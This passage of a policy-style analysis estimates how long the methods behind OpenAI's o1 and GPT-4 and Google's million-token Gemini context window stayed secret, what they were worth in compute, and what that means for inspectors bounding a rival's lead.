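Many others had expected a different method. When the Q* story broke, Understanding AI made what it called an educated guess that OpenAI was combining a language model with the kind of tree search that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. In tree search, a program explores many possible next steps, scores each one and expands the most promising. The guess was reasonable given the public evidence. Before joining OpenAI, Brown had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy. In May 2023, OpenAI had also published work on a model that graded every step of a maths solution, for which it paid people to mark 800,000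 steps. Such a grader, called a process reward model, would provide the scores a tree search needs. OpenAI's own earlier publications therefore misled outsiders, probably unintentionally.

Understanding AI got part of the answer right in 2023. It predicted that reinforcement learning would play a role and that the approach would need an automatic way to check solutions.

Researchers trying to replicate o1 were still pursuing the wrong method in the autumn of 2024. A group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University began work on the day of o1's release and reported its progress less than four weeks later in *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes four ways of constructing long chains of thought. In its main effort, the group trained a process reward model, used it to build trees of reasoning steps, and turned those trees into long texts that included the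 wrong turns and corrections. It then fine-tuned a small maths model on 327 of these texts. The model scored about 8 percentage points higher on MATH than one trained only on direct solutions, and the group believed it had found the most important component of o1.

They were right that the model has to learn to make mistakes and recover from them. But R1 showed that a developer doesn't need to write examples of recovery by hand or generate them with tree search, because the behavior appears when reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. Interconnects observed that by January 2025, attempts to replicate o1 had moved strongly away from explicit search.

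The Shanghai project's sequel, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), came out in November and reported beating o1-preview by "simple distillation". It also proposed scoring replications of o1 purely on how openly their makers documented them. This makes sense because a high benchmark score does not show whether a group found the method or only copied the results of someone who had.

DeepSeek had a head start. In early 2024, months before o1, it published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted by Second Thoughts, pointed out that DeepSeek's papers from that year show the company already trying to make language models reason through reinforcement learning. When OpenAI's graphs showed that results kept improving with scale, DeepSeek had the algorithm, the right kind of data and some experience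 with both, so it mostly had to do more of what it was already doing.

### Was R1 an independent reproduction?

If DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs, R1 shows how fast a capability can be copied but is poor evidence of how fast a method can be rediscovered. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had done this. Second Thoughts also repeated a rumour that DeepSeek had obtained o1's raw chains of thought, but called the claims against DeepSeek unsubstantiated.

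DeepSeek responded to the suspicion during peer review of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that R1's base model had trained on text from the web, so it would have picked up any AI-generated material there. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check its account. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the training method was good enough without any copying.

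The strongest evidence that DeepSeek had the method is that other groups could follow its published recipe and get strong results from reinforcement learning alone. This holds whatever DeepSeek did in private. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, also publicly congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

This kind of independence is still limited. DeepSeek knew that OpenAI had succeeded and that the method was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and it may have known more. Hendrycks believes that further details, including which dead ends to avoid, had spread through conversations at parties in San Francisco. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 therefore show how long a capable team needs when it has a good hint.

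### What the secret was worth in compute

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added little compute. By these estimates, DeepSeek came close to o1's performance with about a tenth of the compute.

Both models had reasoning training, so this ratio reflects other differences between the developers, mainly how cheaply DeepSeek could train its base model, rather than the value of the secret. Measuring that value requires comparing models with and without reasoning training. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates the gain at roughly tenfold. This estimate is an informed judgement, not a measurement, but no better published figure seems to exist.

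OpenAI's results suggest why a single multiplier is hard to find. If o1 did start from GPT-4o, the differences between them come mostly from the new training and the longer thinking time. The score rose from 12% to 74% on AIME and from 60.3% to 94.8% on MATH. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o already scored 88.0% and the reasoning models scored only a few points higher. People who compared o1-preview's answers with GPT-4o's preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for maths, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some writing tasks. No realistic increase in pre-training would have taken GPT-4o to 74% on AIME in 2024, so the multiplier for competition maths could be far above 10. For general knowledge, it was probably not much above 1.

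The higher figure matters to a state setting a worst-case bound if the capability it fears depends on reasoning, as weapons design or hacking might.

If tenfold is a fair average, the gain equals 2.1 years of ordinary progress at g = 3, or one year at g = 10. OpenAI held the method for about ten months before releasing anything. For a lead of that length, the formula M = g^L gives a multiplier of 2.5 at g = 3 and 6.8 at g = 10. Because reasoning training, like the Transformer, was a jump, even the cautious rate of g = 10 gives too low an answer for the summer of 2024, though too high a one for November 2023, when the system could do grade-school maths.

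Reasoning training would also have barely shown up in a compute inspection. The reasoning stage of R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, Scientific American reports, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Inspectors who counted every operation would have seen a total about 5% higher than for the base model alone. A reasoning model also uses more compute after training, because it writes thousands of extra words of working for each question, but an agreement that limits only training compute would not count that.

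The gain was also still growing. OpenAI's graphs showed accuracy rising with each increase in reinforcement learning, and the first reasoning models had used very little of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in early 2025 that several companies could suddenly produce good reasoning models because none had yet spent much on reinforcement learning, and that this opportunity would soon end. If he was right, a developer that kept such a method secret for several years and kept spending more on it would gain a larger multiplier, and outsiders could not match its results cheaply even after learning how the method worked.

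### The effect of knowing that it works

Second Thoughts called it puzzling how easy R1 looked, and asked why Google, Meta and the others had not added reasoning to a language model earlier if a small company could do it within months. The basic ideas were public, and rumours about OpenAI's work had been circulating since November 2023.

Altman's explanation was that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will work. Hendrycks thought DeepSeek's success was mostly due to the proof of concept, because it led companies to set up teams to replicate the result. According to Brown, OpenAI itself had taken years, and much of that research had failed. A follower could skip the failures and, just as important, justify the expense to its managers.

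Competitors seem to respond to a public demonstration, but not to leaks they can dismiss as hype. During the ten months of leaks, they could read that OpenAI had a breakthrough in maths, and later that it involved post-training and resembled STaR, but none of them released a reasoning model. Two months before o1-preview appeared, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) still placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon". Redwood Research has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method. Once OpenAI released a working model and published graphs, R1-Lite followed in ten weeks.

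Another explanation for the followers' speed is that they were already close to developing reasoning models. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all experimenting with reasoning in mid-2024, and DeepSeek already had GRPO. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but it is impossible to tell how much each contributed because nobody can observe how quickly the followers would have progressed without o1.

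AlphaFold 2 is a second example, from a field with fewer competitors. In late 2020, at a blind contest called CASP14, DeepMind showed that its system predicted protein shapes far better than anything before it. DeepMind disclosed that the system went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a structure, that it used attention (the mechanism at the heart of the Transformer), and that one component accounted for the way molecules rotate in space. It held back the exact architecture, the training objectives and the tricks that made the system work.

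A small academic team built its own version of AlphaFold 2, called RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. It published the system on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind released its paper. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of structural similarity and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to numbers that Epoch AI read off a chart. The academics used perhaps half as much compute (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP against 3 × 10^21), which may explain some of the gap, although Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient system overall. Working from a demonstration and an outline, the team recovered most of the advance in those seven months. It is impossible to know how long the rest would have taken without DeepMind's paper.

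In both cases the delay is measured from a convincing public demonstration, which a government programme that releases nothing would not provide. Without one, rivals could need much longer than the four to nine months they took with reasoning models, though they would probably get there eventually. DeepSeek was working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared, and several well-funded companies were exploring the same area, so this particular secret seems unlikely to have lasted more than another year or two.

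## How long did the training methods behind GPT-4 stay secret?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eighteen months before o1. Anyone who tried o1 could see that it worked through a problem before answering, but using GPT-4 gave no comparable clue to how OpenAI had trained it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a Transformer trained to predict the next token and then trained further using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

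Outsiders have since learned a good deal about two of GPT-4's pre-training methods. The model almost certainly used a mixture-of-experts architecture. People at OpenAI also reportedly knew how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data before DeepMind published the answer in March 2022.

### How a mixture-of-experts model saves compute

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses all its parameters to process every token. Many of these parameters are in feed-forward networks, one per layer, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer sends the token only to the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

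The rule of six operations per parameter per token therefore applies only to the active parameters. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises the most detailed leaked account. In that account, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, uses two experts for each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Two experts have 222 billion parameters in total, so training took at least 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A dense model with all 1.8 trillion parameters would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times as much. But the dense model would also have performed better, so the efficiency multiplier was smaller than eight.

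The mixture-of-experts idea was nearly 30 years old by 2023 and did not originate at OpenAI. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for language models in 2017, and Google later used it in its Switch Transformer. Most developers still trained dense models. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) listed GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA as dense models and thought they could easily name 50 companies using the same dense design.

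One likely reason is that mixture-of-experts models are harder to train. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, found that poor balance between experts made the whole model worse. It also found that these models need much larger batches (the amount of text a model processes between updates), because each expert learns from only part of every batch. A developer who had read Google's papers in 2021 knew what to build, but OpenAI kept secret whether the design was worthwhile in a run costing tens of millions of dollars, and which settings to use.

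### From the end of training to the leak

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. Cloutier and colleagues put the gap at 218 days, which means training ended around 8 August 2022, and Redwood Research also gives roughly seven months. Both figures fit OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Willison, in which the company said it spent six months aligning the model.

Counting from August 2022 understates how long OpenAI had the method, probably by several months. Shortly after the main training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by extrapolating from small models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company therefore already understood how its training recipe behaved. A run of this size takes months, and the small models were trained before it.

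The first public account appeared on 24 January 2023, before GPT-4 was released. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Dylan Patel (2023) argued that dense models would soon become unaffordable to train. He estimated that training one with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion. He promised subscribers an account of the techniques OpenAI would use in GPT-4 to get past this limit. Patel and Wong later wrote that the January article had revealed GPT-4's architecture at a high level.

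The wider public began to hear about GPT-4's design in June. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's Bing AI work, hinted at it on 19 June. The next day George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving startup, described GPT-4 as a mixture of eight 220-billion-parameter models. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch who worked at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same, and guessed that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". On 10 July, Patel and Wong published a much fuller account for subscribers, and its details soon leaked onto Twitter.

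OpenAI did not confirm any of this at the time, and the accounts differ. One gives eight experts of 220 billion parameters and the other 16 of 111 billion, but both total nearly 1.8 trillion, so they may share an origin and should not count as fully independent. Later evidence fits them. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive showed a 1.8-trillion-parameter model labelled "GPT-MoE" at the company's March 2024 conference, and that many people took it to be GPT-4. OpenAI also described its open-weight gpt-oss models as mixture-of-experts Transformers when it released them. GPT-4's general architecture is close to certain, but the exact numbers are less so.

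### When an open equivalent appeared

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-4's training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's account for subscribers | 24 January 2023 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4's release | 14 March 2023 | 7.2 |
| Hotz's public description | 20 June 2023 | 10.4 |
| Patel and Wong's detailed account | 10 July 2023 | 11 |
| Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model | December 2023 | 16 |
| DeepSeekMoE, with many smaller experts | January 2024 | 17 |
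| DeepSeek-V3 matches GPT-4o | December 2024 | 28 |

The best estimate is that the method stayed secret for sixteen months, until the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral, a working mixture-of-experts language model that anyone could download and study. Mixtral was much smaller and less capable than GPT-4, so it did not show that the approach worked at GPT-4's scale.

An open model of similar capability took about a year longer. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined benchmark measure. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reached 86 in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, reached 94.1 that December. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4, but Cloutier and colleagues think OpenAI built it mainly to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter, so DeepSeek-V3 is a reasonable match for GPT-4 too. Much of the 28 months was due to the cost of such a model rather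 than ignorance of the method.

OpenAI may also have been alone for less than sixteen months, since Google had published on these models for years and could have been training large ones privately. It is unclear whether the leak helped Mistral. Mixtral came out less than six months after Hotz's post, but Google's papers had been available all along. The leak may only have persuaded some developers that the approach was worth the effort.

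### What the architecture was worth

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure the efficiency multiplier, which is how many times as much compute a dense model needs to match the quality of a mixture-of-experts model. The multiplier rose as they activated a smaller share of the experts, down to 0.8%, the lowest share they tried. It also rose with the compute budget.

Their formula predicted that at 10^22 FLOP, a model with many small experts, about 3% of them active, would be more than 7 times as compute-efficient as a dense model. They tested this by training a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about a seventh of the compute.

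OpenAI's design in 2022 probably saved less. It reportedly used two of 16 experts, or 12.5%, and the experts were large. For that layout and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of roughly 3- to 5-fold, depending on the assumed size of the experts. This is a long extrapolation, since they fitted the formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a lower estimate of 2-fold, or perhaps 3-fold with DeepSeek-V3's refinements, and Gundlach and colleagues also assumed 2-fold. How far the gain keeps growing with compute is also unsettled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) treats adding experts as mainly a constant improvement in some conditions.

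A threefold gain is a fair guess for GPT-4. It equals one year of progress at g = 3 and about six months at g = 10.

Some of the architecture's benefit is in lower running costs rather than in training compute. Patel and Wong argue that OpenAI chose it largely to make GPT-4 affordable to run, since a dense model with a trillion parameters would have been too slow for live users even on Nvidia's newest chips. A state programme with few users would care less about running costs.

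Because the idea had been published, a bound on OpenAI's lead depends on how the analyst defines the public baseline. In 2022, an analyst would have credited OpenAI with about a threefold lead from this method if the baseline was the models outsiders had actually trained, but with no lead if it was what the papers described. The baseline of trained models is safer for a worst-case bound, because a published technique that nobody outside trusts enough to use can give a secretive developer the same advantage as an unpublished one.

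### The correction to the scaling rule

Chinchilla scaling, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in March 2022, corrected the rule that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed at OpenAI in 2020. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute, the two rules are

Kaplan: N ∝ C^0.73, D ∝ C^0.27

Hoffmann: N ∝ C^0.5, D ∝ C^0.5

Under the older rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times the data, while under the newer one it would increase each by a factor of 10. DeepMind demonstrated the difference with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both took about the same compute to train, but Chinchilla was trained on roughly four times as much text.

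*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to details of their experiments. The models were small, and the parameter count left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model. Every run also used the same length of warm-up, the opening phase in which the training steps grow to full size. A competitor could have found the mistake by carefully repeating the experiments on a larger scale.

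DeepMind's paper also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed data from DeepMind's plots and could not reproduce one of DeepMind's three estimates. Its stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have required over 600,000 experiments, and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. The rule has still held up. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the best exponents for size and data were 0.54 and 0.46 for dense models, and 0.51 and 0.49 for mixture-of-experts models.

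### Who knew it before DeepMind published?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. He names no source and gives no dates. The claim is hearsay, but it is plausible because he talks regularly to researchers at both companies and says that some of them occasionally tell him things that look like important proprietary information.

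OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had trained the model's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 20. OpenAI evidently did not know the rule when it planned GPT-3, so it could have kept the rule secret for at most 22 months before they published it, and possibly for only a few weeks.

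The two companies may not have discovered the rule separately. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the 2020 paper. They may have found the correction at Anthropic, or before they left OpenAI, in which case it was over a year old when DeepMind published.

The leaked description of GPT-4 is weak evidence that OpenAI knew DeepMind's result before it was published. Thirteen trillion tokens is almost 60 for every parameter in the two active experts. OpenAI finished that run little more than four months after DeepMind's paper came out, and it first had to collect the text and test smaller models, so it may well have planned to use that much data before it could read the paper. But there were other reasons to do so. Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models do best with more data and fewer active parameters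 than dense models, and a model with fewer active parameters is also cheaper to run.

### What knowing the rule saved

To reach their 3.7-fold estimate for 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, though they acknowledge that nobody knows what recipe many developers used. GPT-3 is a more concrete case because its size and data are public.

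DeepMind's fitted formula for loss implies that a better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce the estimate behind that formula, and their corrected constants reduce the saving from 3-fold to about 1.6-fold. At g = 3, a 3-fold saving is equivalent to one year of progress and a 1.6-fold saving to five months.

Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with GPT-4's budget of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have trained a model with about 10 trillion parameters on only 300 billion tokens of text. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, such a model would need about 60 times as much compute as a well-balanced one. A developer would probably notice the problem before going that far, but even a partial version of the mistake would have wasted a lot of compute. The advantage of holding this kind of secret depends on how large a mistake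 other developers are still making.

### How the two secrets ended

Both secrets ended without OpenAI publishing anything. People who knew about GPT-4's architecture talked, and the first account reached paying readers seven weeks before the model's release. Withholding the product would not have prevented that leak. However, outsiders would have had less reason to ask about a model they had never heard of, and a government could guard its staff more closely than OpenAI did.

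Better security would not have protected the scaling rule, because DeepMind found it by running its own experiments. Once the formula was published, other developers could use it without spending time reproducing it. By January 2023, according to Patel, most developers of dense models were following it. Even a developer that never leaks can lose a secret this way if someone else is studying the same question with enough compute to find the answer.

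It also requires the other discoverer to publish. If DeepMind had not published, three leading companies might have known the rule while the public baseline stayed where Kaplan and colleagues had left it. A state that relied on published research would then overestimate its rival's lead over its own companies, or fail to see that the rival had a lead over the public baseline. It could avoid these errors if it were able to ask its companies what they knew privately.

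OpenAI may briefly have held two secrets in early 2022, a working mixture-of-experts recipe and the scaling rule. If so, multiplying their gains gives a lead of 5- to 9-fold, or one and a half to two years at g = 3. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that multiplying overstates combined gains, so the true lead was probably smaller. DeepMind then published the scaling rule before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which ended that part of the lead.

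## How long did rivals take to match Google's million-token context window?

On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could take in 1 million tokens at once. Google's previous model handled 32,000, and the longest window in Epoch AI's records before then was 200,000, for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Alibaba sold a model with a million-token window within nine months. Rivals took between six months and a little over a year to match how well Gemini 1.5 used long inputs, depending on the test. People outside Google still disagree about whether Google had a secret method or just hardware better suited to long inputs.

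### Why long inputs are expensive

A Transformer processes each token by comparing it with every earlier token and drawing information from the most relevant ones, a step called attention. Doubling the number of tokens also doubles the average number of comparisons per token, so the work of attention quadruples. Going from 32,000 tokens to 1 million multiplies it by nearly 1,000.

The model's other calculations grow only in proportion to the input. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Reading n tokens takes roughly

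attention: 2 × n² × 8,192 × 80 FLOP

everything else: 2 × n × 70 billion FLOP

Attention accounts for about 7% of the total compute at 8,000 tokens. At 1 million tokens, it takes 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, nine times as much as everything else combined.

Long inputs also require a lot of memory. While a model writes its answer, it stores results for every earlier token in a KV cache, and the cache grows in proportion to the input. Willison reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M needs at least 320 GB of chip memory for a million tokens, as much as four of the largest A100s hold.

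Training on short texts also never exposes a model to tokens a million places apart. Developers address this by changing the position encoding, the signal that marks each token's place, for instance by rescaling it so that a long input falls within the range used in training. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists several published ways of doing this.

Ring attention spreads the memory over many chips. Each chip holds one piece of the input and passes its stored results to the next chip in a ring until every piece has been compared with every other. The total amount of computation stays the same. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) reported that the method allowed training on sequences of over 30 million tokens, using a large group of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The paper came out four months before Gemini 1.5.

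Other methods reduce the computation itself. DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a lightweight scoring step to pick 2,048 earlier tokens and applies full attention only to those. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear replaces attention in three quarters of its layers with a running summary of fixed size. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* calculates that DeepSeek's method makes input tokens about 3 times cheaper and output tokens 7 times cheaper at 128,000 tokens, and that Kimi Linear runs 6.3 times faster at 1 million. Computation still grows quadratically with context length in both methods, because DeepSeek's scoring step covers every earlier token and Moonshot kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers after finding that the model did worse without it. Both methods were public by the end of 2025.

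### What Google announced

Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini 1.5 Pro found a fact hidden in a text of up to 1 million tokens 99% of the time. Google had also tested 10 million tokens internally. At first, only a limited group of customers could use the full million, and the standard window was 128,000 tokens.

In its announcement, Google credited a mixture-of-experts architecture and unspecified "machine learning innovations" but named no attention method. It also published a technical report, but two months later Stratechery's *Gemini 1.5 and Google’s Nature* observed that the company still hadn't said how it made the model.

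Google may not have had a million-token window for long before the launch. According to *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), the team originally aimed for 128,000 tokens, until the researcher Nikolay Savinov suggested 1 million. His colleague Denis Teplyashin described a series of breakthroughs that raised the limit to 512,000, then 1 million, and "just recently" 10 million, but neither researcher gave dates.

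### Who else accepted a million tokens

Anthropic announced in March 2024, within weeks of Google, that all three of its Claude 3 models could accept over 1 million tokens. It launched them with a limit of 200,000 and offered the longer window only to selected customers. It opened the longer window more widely in August 2025, in a public test with Claude Sonnet 4, and charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000. If the 2024 announcement was true, Anthropic already had the method, and the 17-month delay was probably due to cost and low demand. Here too, the release date is a poor guide to when the company had the method.

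Small developers also reached a million tokens quickly, at least nominally. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 with a window of 8,000 tokens, and the startup GradientAI extended it to 1 million. A version of the Chinese model GLM-4 had the same limit. Alibaba followed with Qwen Turbo in November 2024 and with open-weight models in January 2025, using a technique called Dual Chunk Attention from a paper published in the same month that Gemini 1.5 appeared. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 1 million in April 2025, fourteen months after Google. *The million token models* notes that by early 2026, window size no longer distinguished the leading models.

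### Nominal and usable length

A context window's nominal length is the most text the model will accept, and its usable length is how much the model can take in and still answer well. Google's 99% score came from the simplest kind of test, called needle in a haystack, in which the model has to find one out-of-place sentence in a long stretch of filler.

Hsieh and colleagues gave 17 models harder tasks. In some, the filler contained many sentences resembling the target. In others, the model had to follow a chain of variables (X2 equals X1, X3 equals X2) scattered through the text, or pick out the most frequent words. They counted a length as usable if the model scored at least as well as the much weaker Llama 2 7B did on 4,000 tokens. Most models were nearly perfect at finding a single sentence, but almost all fell below this threshold before reaching their claimed length. Gemini 1.5 Pro still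 met it at 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested.

A rival matched that result in August 2024, six months after Google's announcement. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports that AI21 Labs' open-weight hybrid model scored 95.1 at 128,000 tokens and Gemini scored 94.4. At 256,000 tokens, Jamba scored 93.9 and Gemini 65.1, but AI21 ran that Gemini test itself and found that the model often refused or failed to answer. The comparison at 128,000 tokens is more trustworthy, though it covers only an eighth of Gemini's window.

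Epoch AI used a stricter measure, the longest input at which a model still gets 80% of answers right. It combined two tests, one of following the plot of a story and another of finding a particular passage in a long conversation that also contains a similar passage.

| Model | Released | Months after Gemini 1.5's announcement | Nominal window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
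| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated version | September 2024 | 7 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| Qwen Turbo | November 2024 | 9 | 1 million | 57 |
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | 10 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | February 2025 | 12 | 200,000 | 11,200 |
| QwQ-32B, open-weight | March 2025 | 13 | 130,000 | 14,300 |
| Llama 4 Scout, open-weight | April 2025 | 14 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 | 1 million | 2,400 |
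| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 14 | 200,000 | 125,900 |

By this measure, a closed rival overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro after ten months and an open one after thirteen. The models with the longest nominal windows were among the worst. But these estimates are very noisy. Epoch AI's figures for four versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between March and June 2025, are 122,500, 13,600, 25,700 and 876,900 tokens, so a threefold difference between two models could easily be chance.

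All the models in the table that overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro were reasoning models, and reasoning probably matters more than their attention method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed only 2,300 tokens when it had to answer immediately, about a fifth of what the same architecture managed with reasoning. Rivals may therefore have caught up on these tests without learning what Google did.

### Long-context performance in late 2026

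Google has since lost its lead at the million-token length. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best over the whole range. Gemini's score for finding the right passage among eight similar ones was 85 on inputs up to 128,000 tokens but 50 over the whole range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed closer to the leaders than the other prominent open-weight models did.

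Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, found in October that leading models from mid-2026 were nearly perfect at simple recall with 512,000 tokens of input. The same models often did no better than a naive guess when they had to track balls under shuffled cups or count coins moving between piles. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve these puzzles, so the models might do better in ordinary use. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similarly steep drop on harder tasks at only 128,000 tokens. Cheap models can struggle even with recall. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol scored 91.5% on a retrieval test, while the budget model Luna scored 41.3%.

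### A secret method or better hardware?

*Google seemingly solved efficient attention*, an essay from December 2025, infers that Google had probably found an undisclosed form of attention whose compute grows more slowly than the square of the input's length, though it labels the idea speculative. Its evidence is that Google's models scored far better for their price than anyone else's on a retrieval test with very long inputs, and that Google was offering a lot of free use of Gemini 3 Pro, apparently a very large model.

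It also contains some evidence against its conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the test and cost less than an earlier preview that very likely had the same architecture, so the gain must have come from further training. Google's engineers credited reinforcement learning for Gemini 3 Flash's strength. One reply to the essay pointed out that Google had already published a long-context architecture called Titans. Another suggested that the secret might be knowing which settings make a published method work. The low price also may not reflect a low cost, since Google can afford to subsidise its users.

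The main alternative explanation is hardware. Asked in February 2024 how Google could handle such long inputs, the DeepMind researcher Sholto Douglas replied that it would have been difficult at a reasonable speed without TPUs and the fast connections between them, according to *The one and a half Gemini*. Savinov told Gartenberg that 10 million tokens was already close to the thermal limit of those chips. In the discussion under *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, its author adds that Google's machines compare well with Nvidia's in how much memory a connected group of chips can share, which leaves more room for the KV cache.

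Rough arithmetic shows that hardware could have been enough. With ordinary attention, 100 A100s at their rated speed could process 1 million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier in about 45 seconds. Processing 10 million tokens would take more than an hour. Gemini's size is unknown, and real chips run below their rated speed. Still, these estimates fit what Google did. It sold the million-token version and, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, held back the 10-million-token version because of its cost.

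Google's prices are also weak evidence that it had not found a way to make attention need little compute at any length. In May 2024 it charged $3.50 per million tokens for prompts up to 128,000 tokens and $7 for longer ones, and it still had a surcharge for long prompts in March 2026. If it had found such a method, a token in a long prompt would cost Google little more than one in a short prompt. But companies also set prices by what customers will pay. Anthropic dropped its own surcharge in March 2026, and few people would conclude from this that it had found such a method.

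Google most likely combined published ideas with a lot of engineering, unusually suitable chips, and perhaps some unpublished tricks. Its staff credit both research and hardware. Nobody outside Google can rule out a larger secret. If Google already had a method as good as Kimi Linear or DeepSeek Sparse Attention in February 2024, it had that method to itself for up to 22 months, longer than the 16 months for GPT-4's architecture. If it had something better that is still unpublished, the secret has lasted almost three years. If hardware explains the result, Google had no secret method.

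### What a secret attention method would be worth

Even a perfect method would add little to the efficiency multiplier for pre-training, because developers do most pre-training on fairly short texts. In the example model, attention takes about 7% of the compute at 8,000 tokens, so eliminating that compute would give a multiplier of 1.08. At g = 3, that is less than a month of progress. The saving would be larger in reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single attempt. It would be largest when people use the finished model.

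An analyst who knew only that Google's context window was five times as long as anyone else's could have credited Google with a year or more of secret progress, even though its advantage in training might have been close to zero. Analysts could make the same mistake about a rival state. Declared compute measures operations but not how much memory the chips have or how fast they exchange data, so a capability that depends on memory will look like the product of a better algorithm. Inspectors could reduce this error by recording the type of chip and how the chips are connected. They could then work out, as in the example of the 100 A100s, whether published methods would be enough to produce the capability on that hardware.

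## How far behind do rivals run, and how much of the gap is secret technique?

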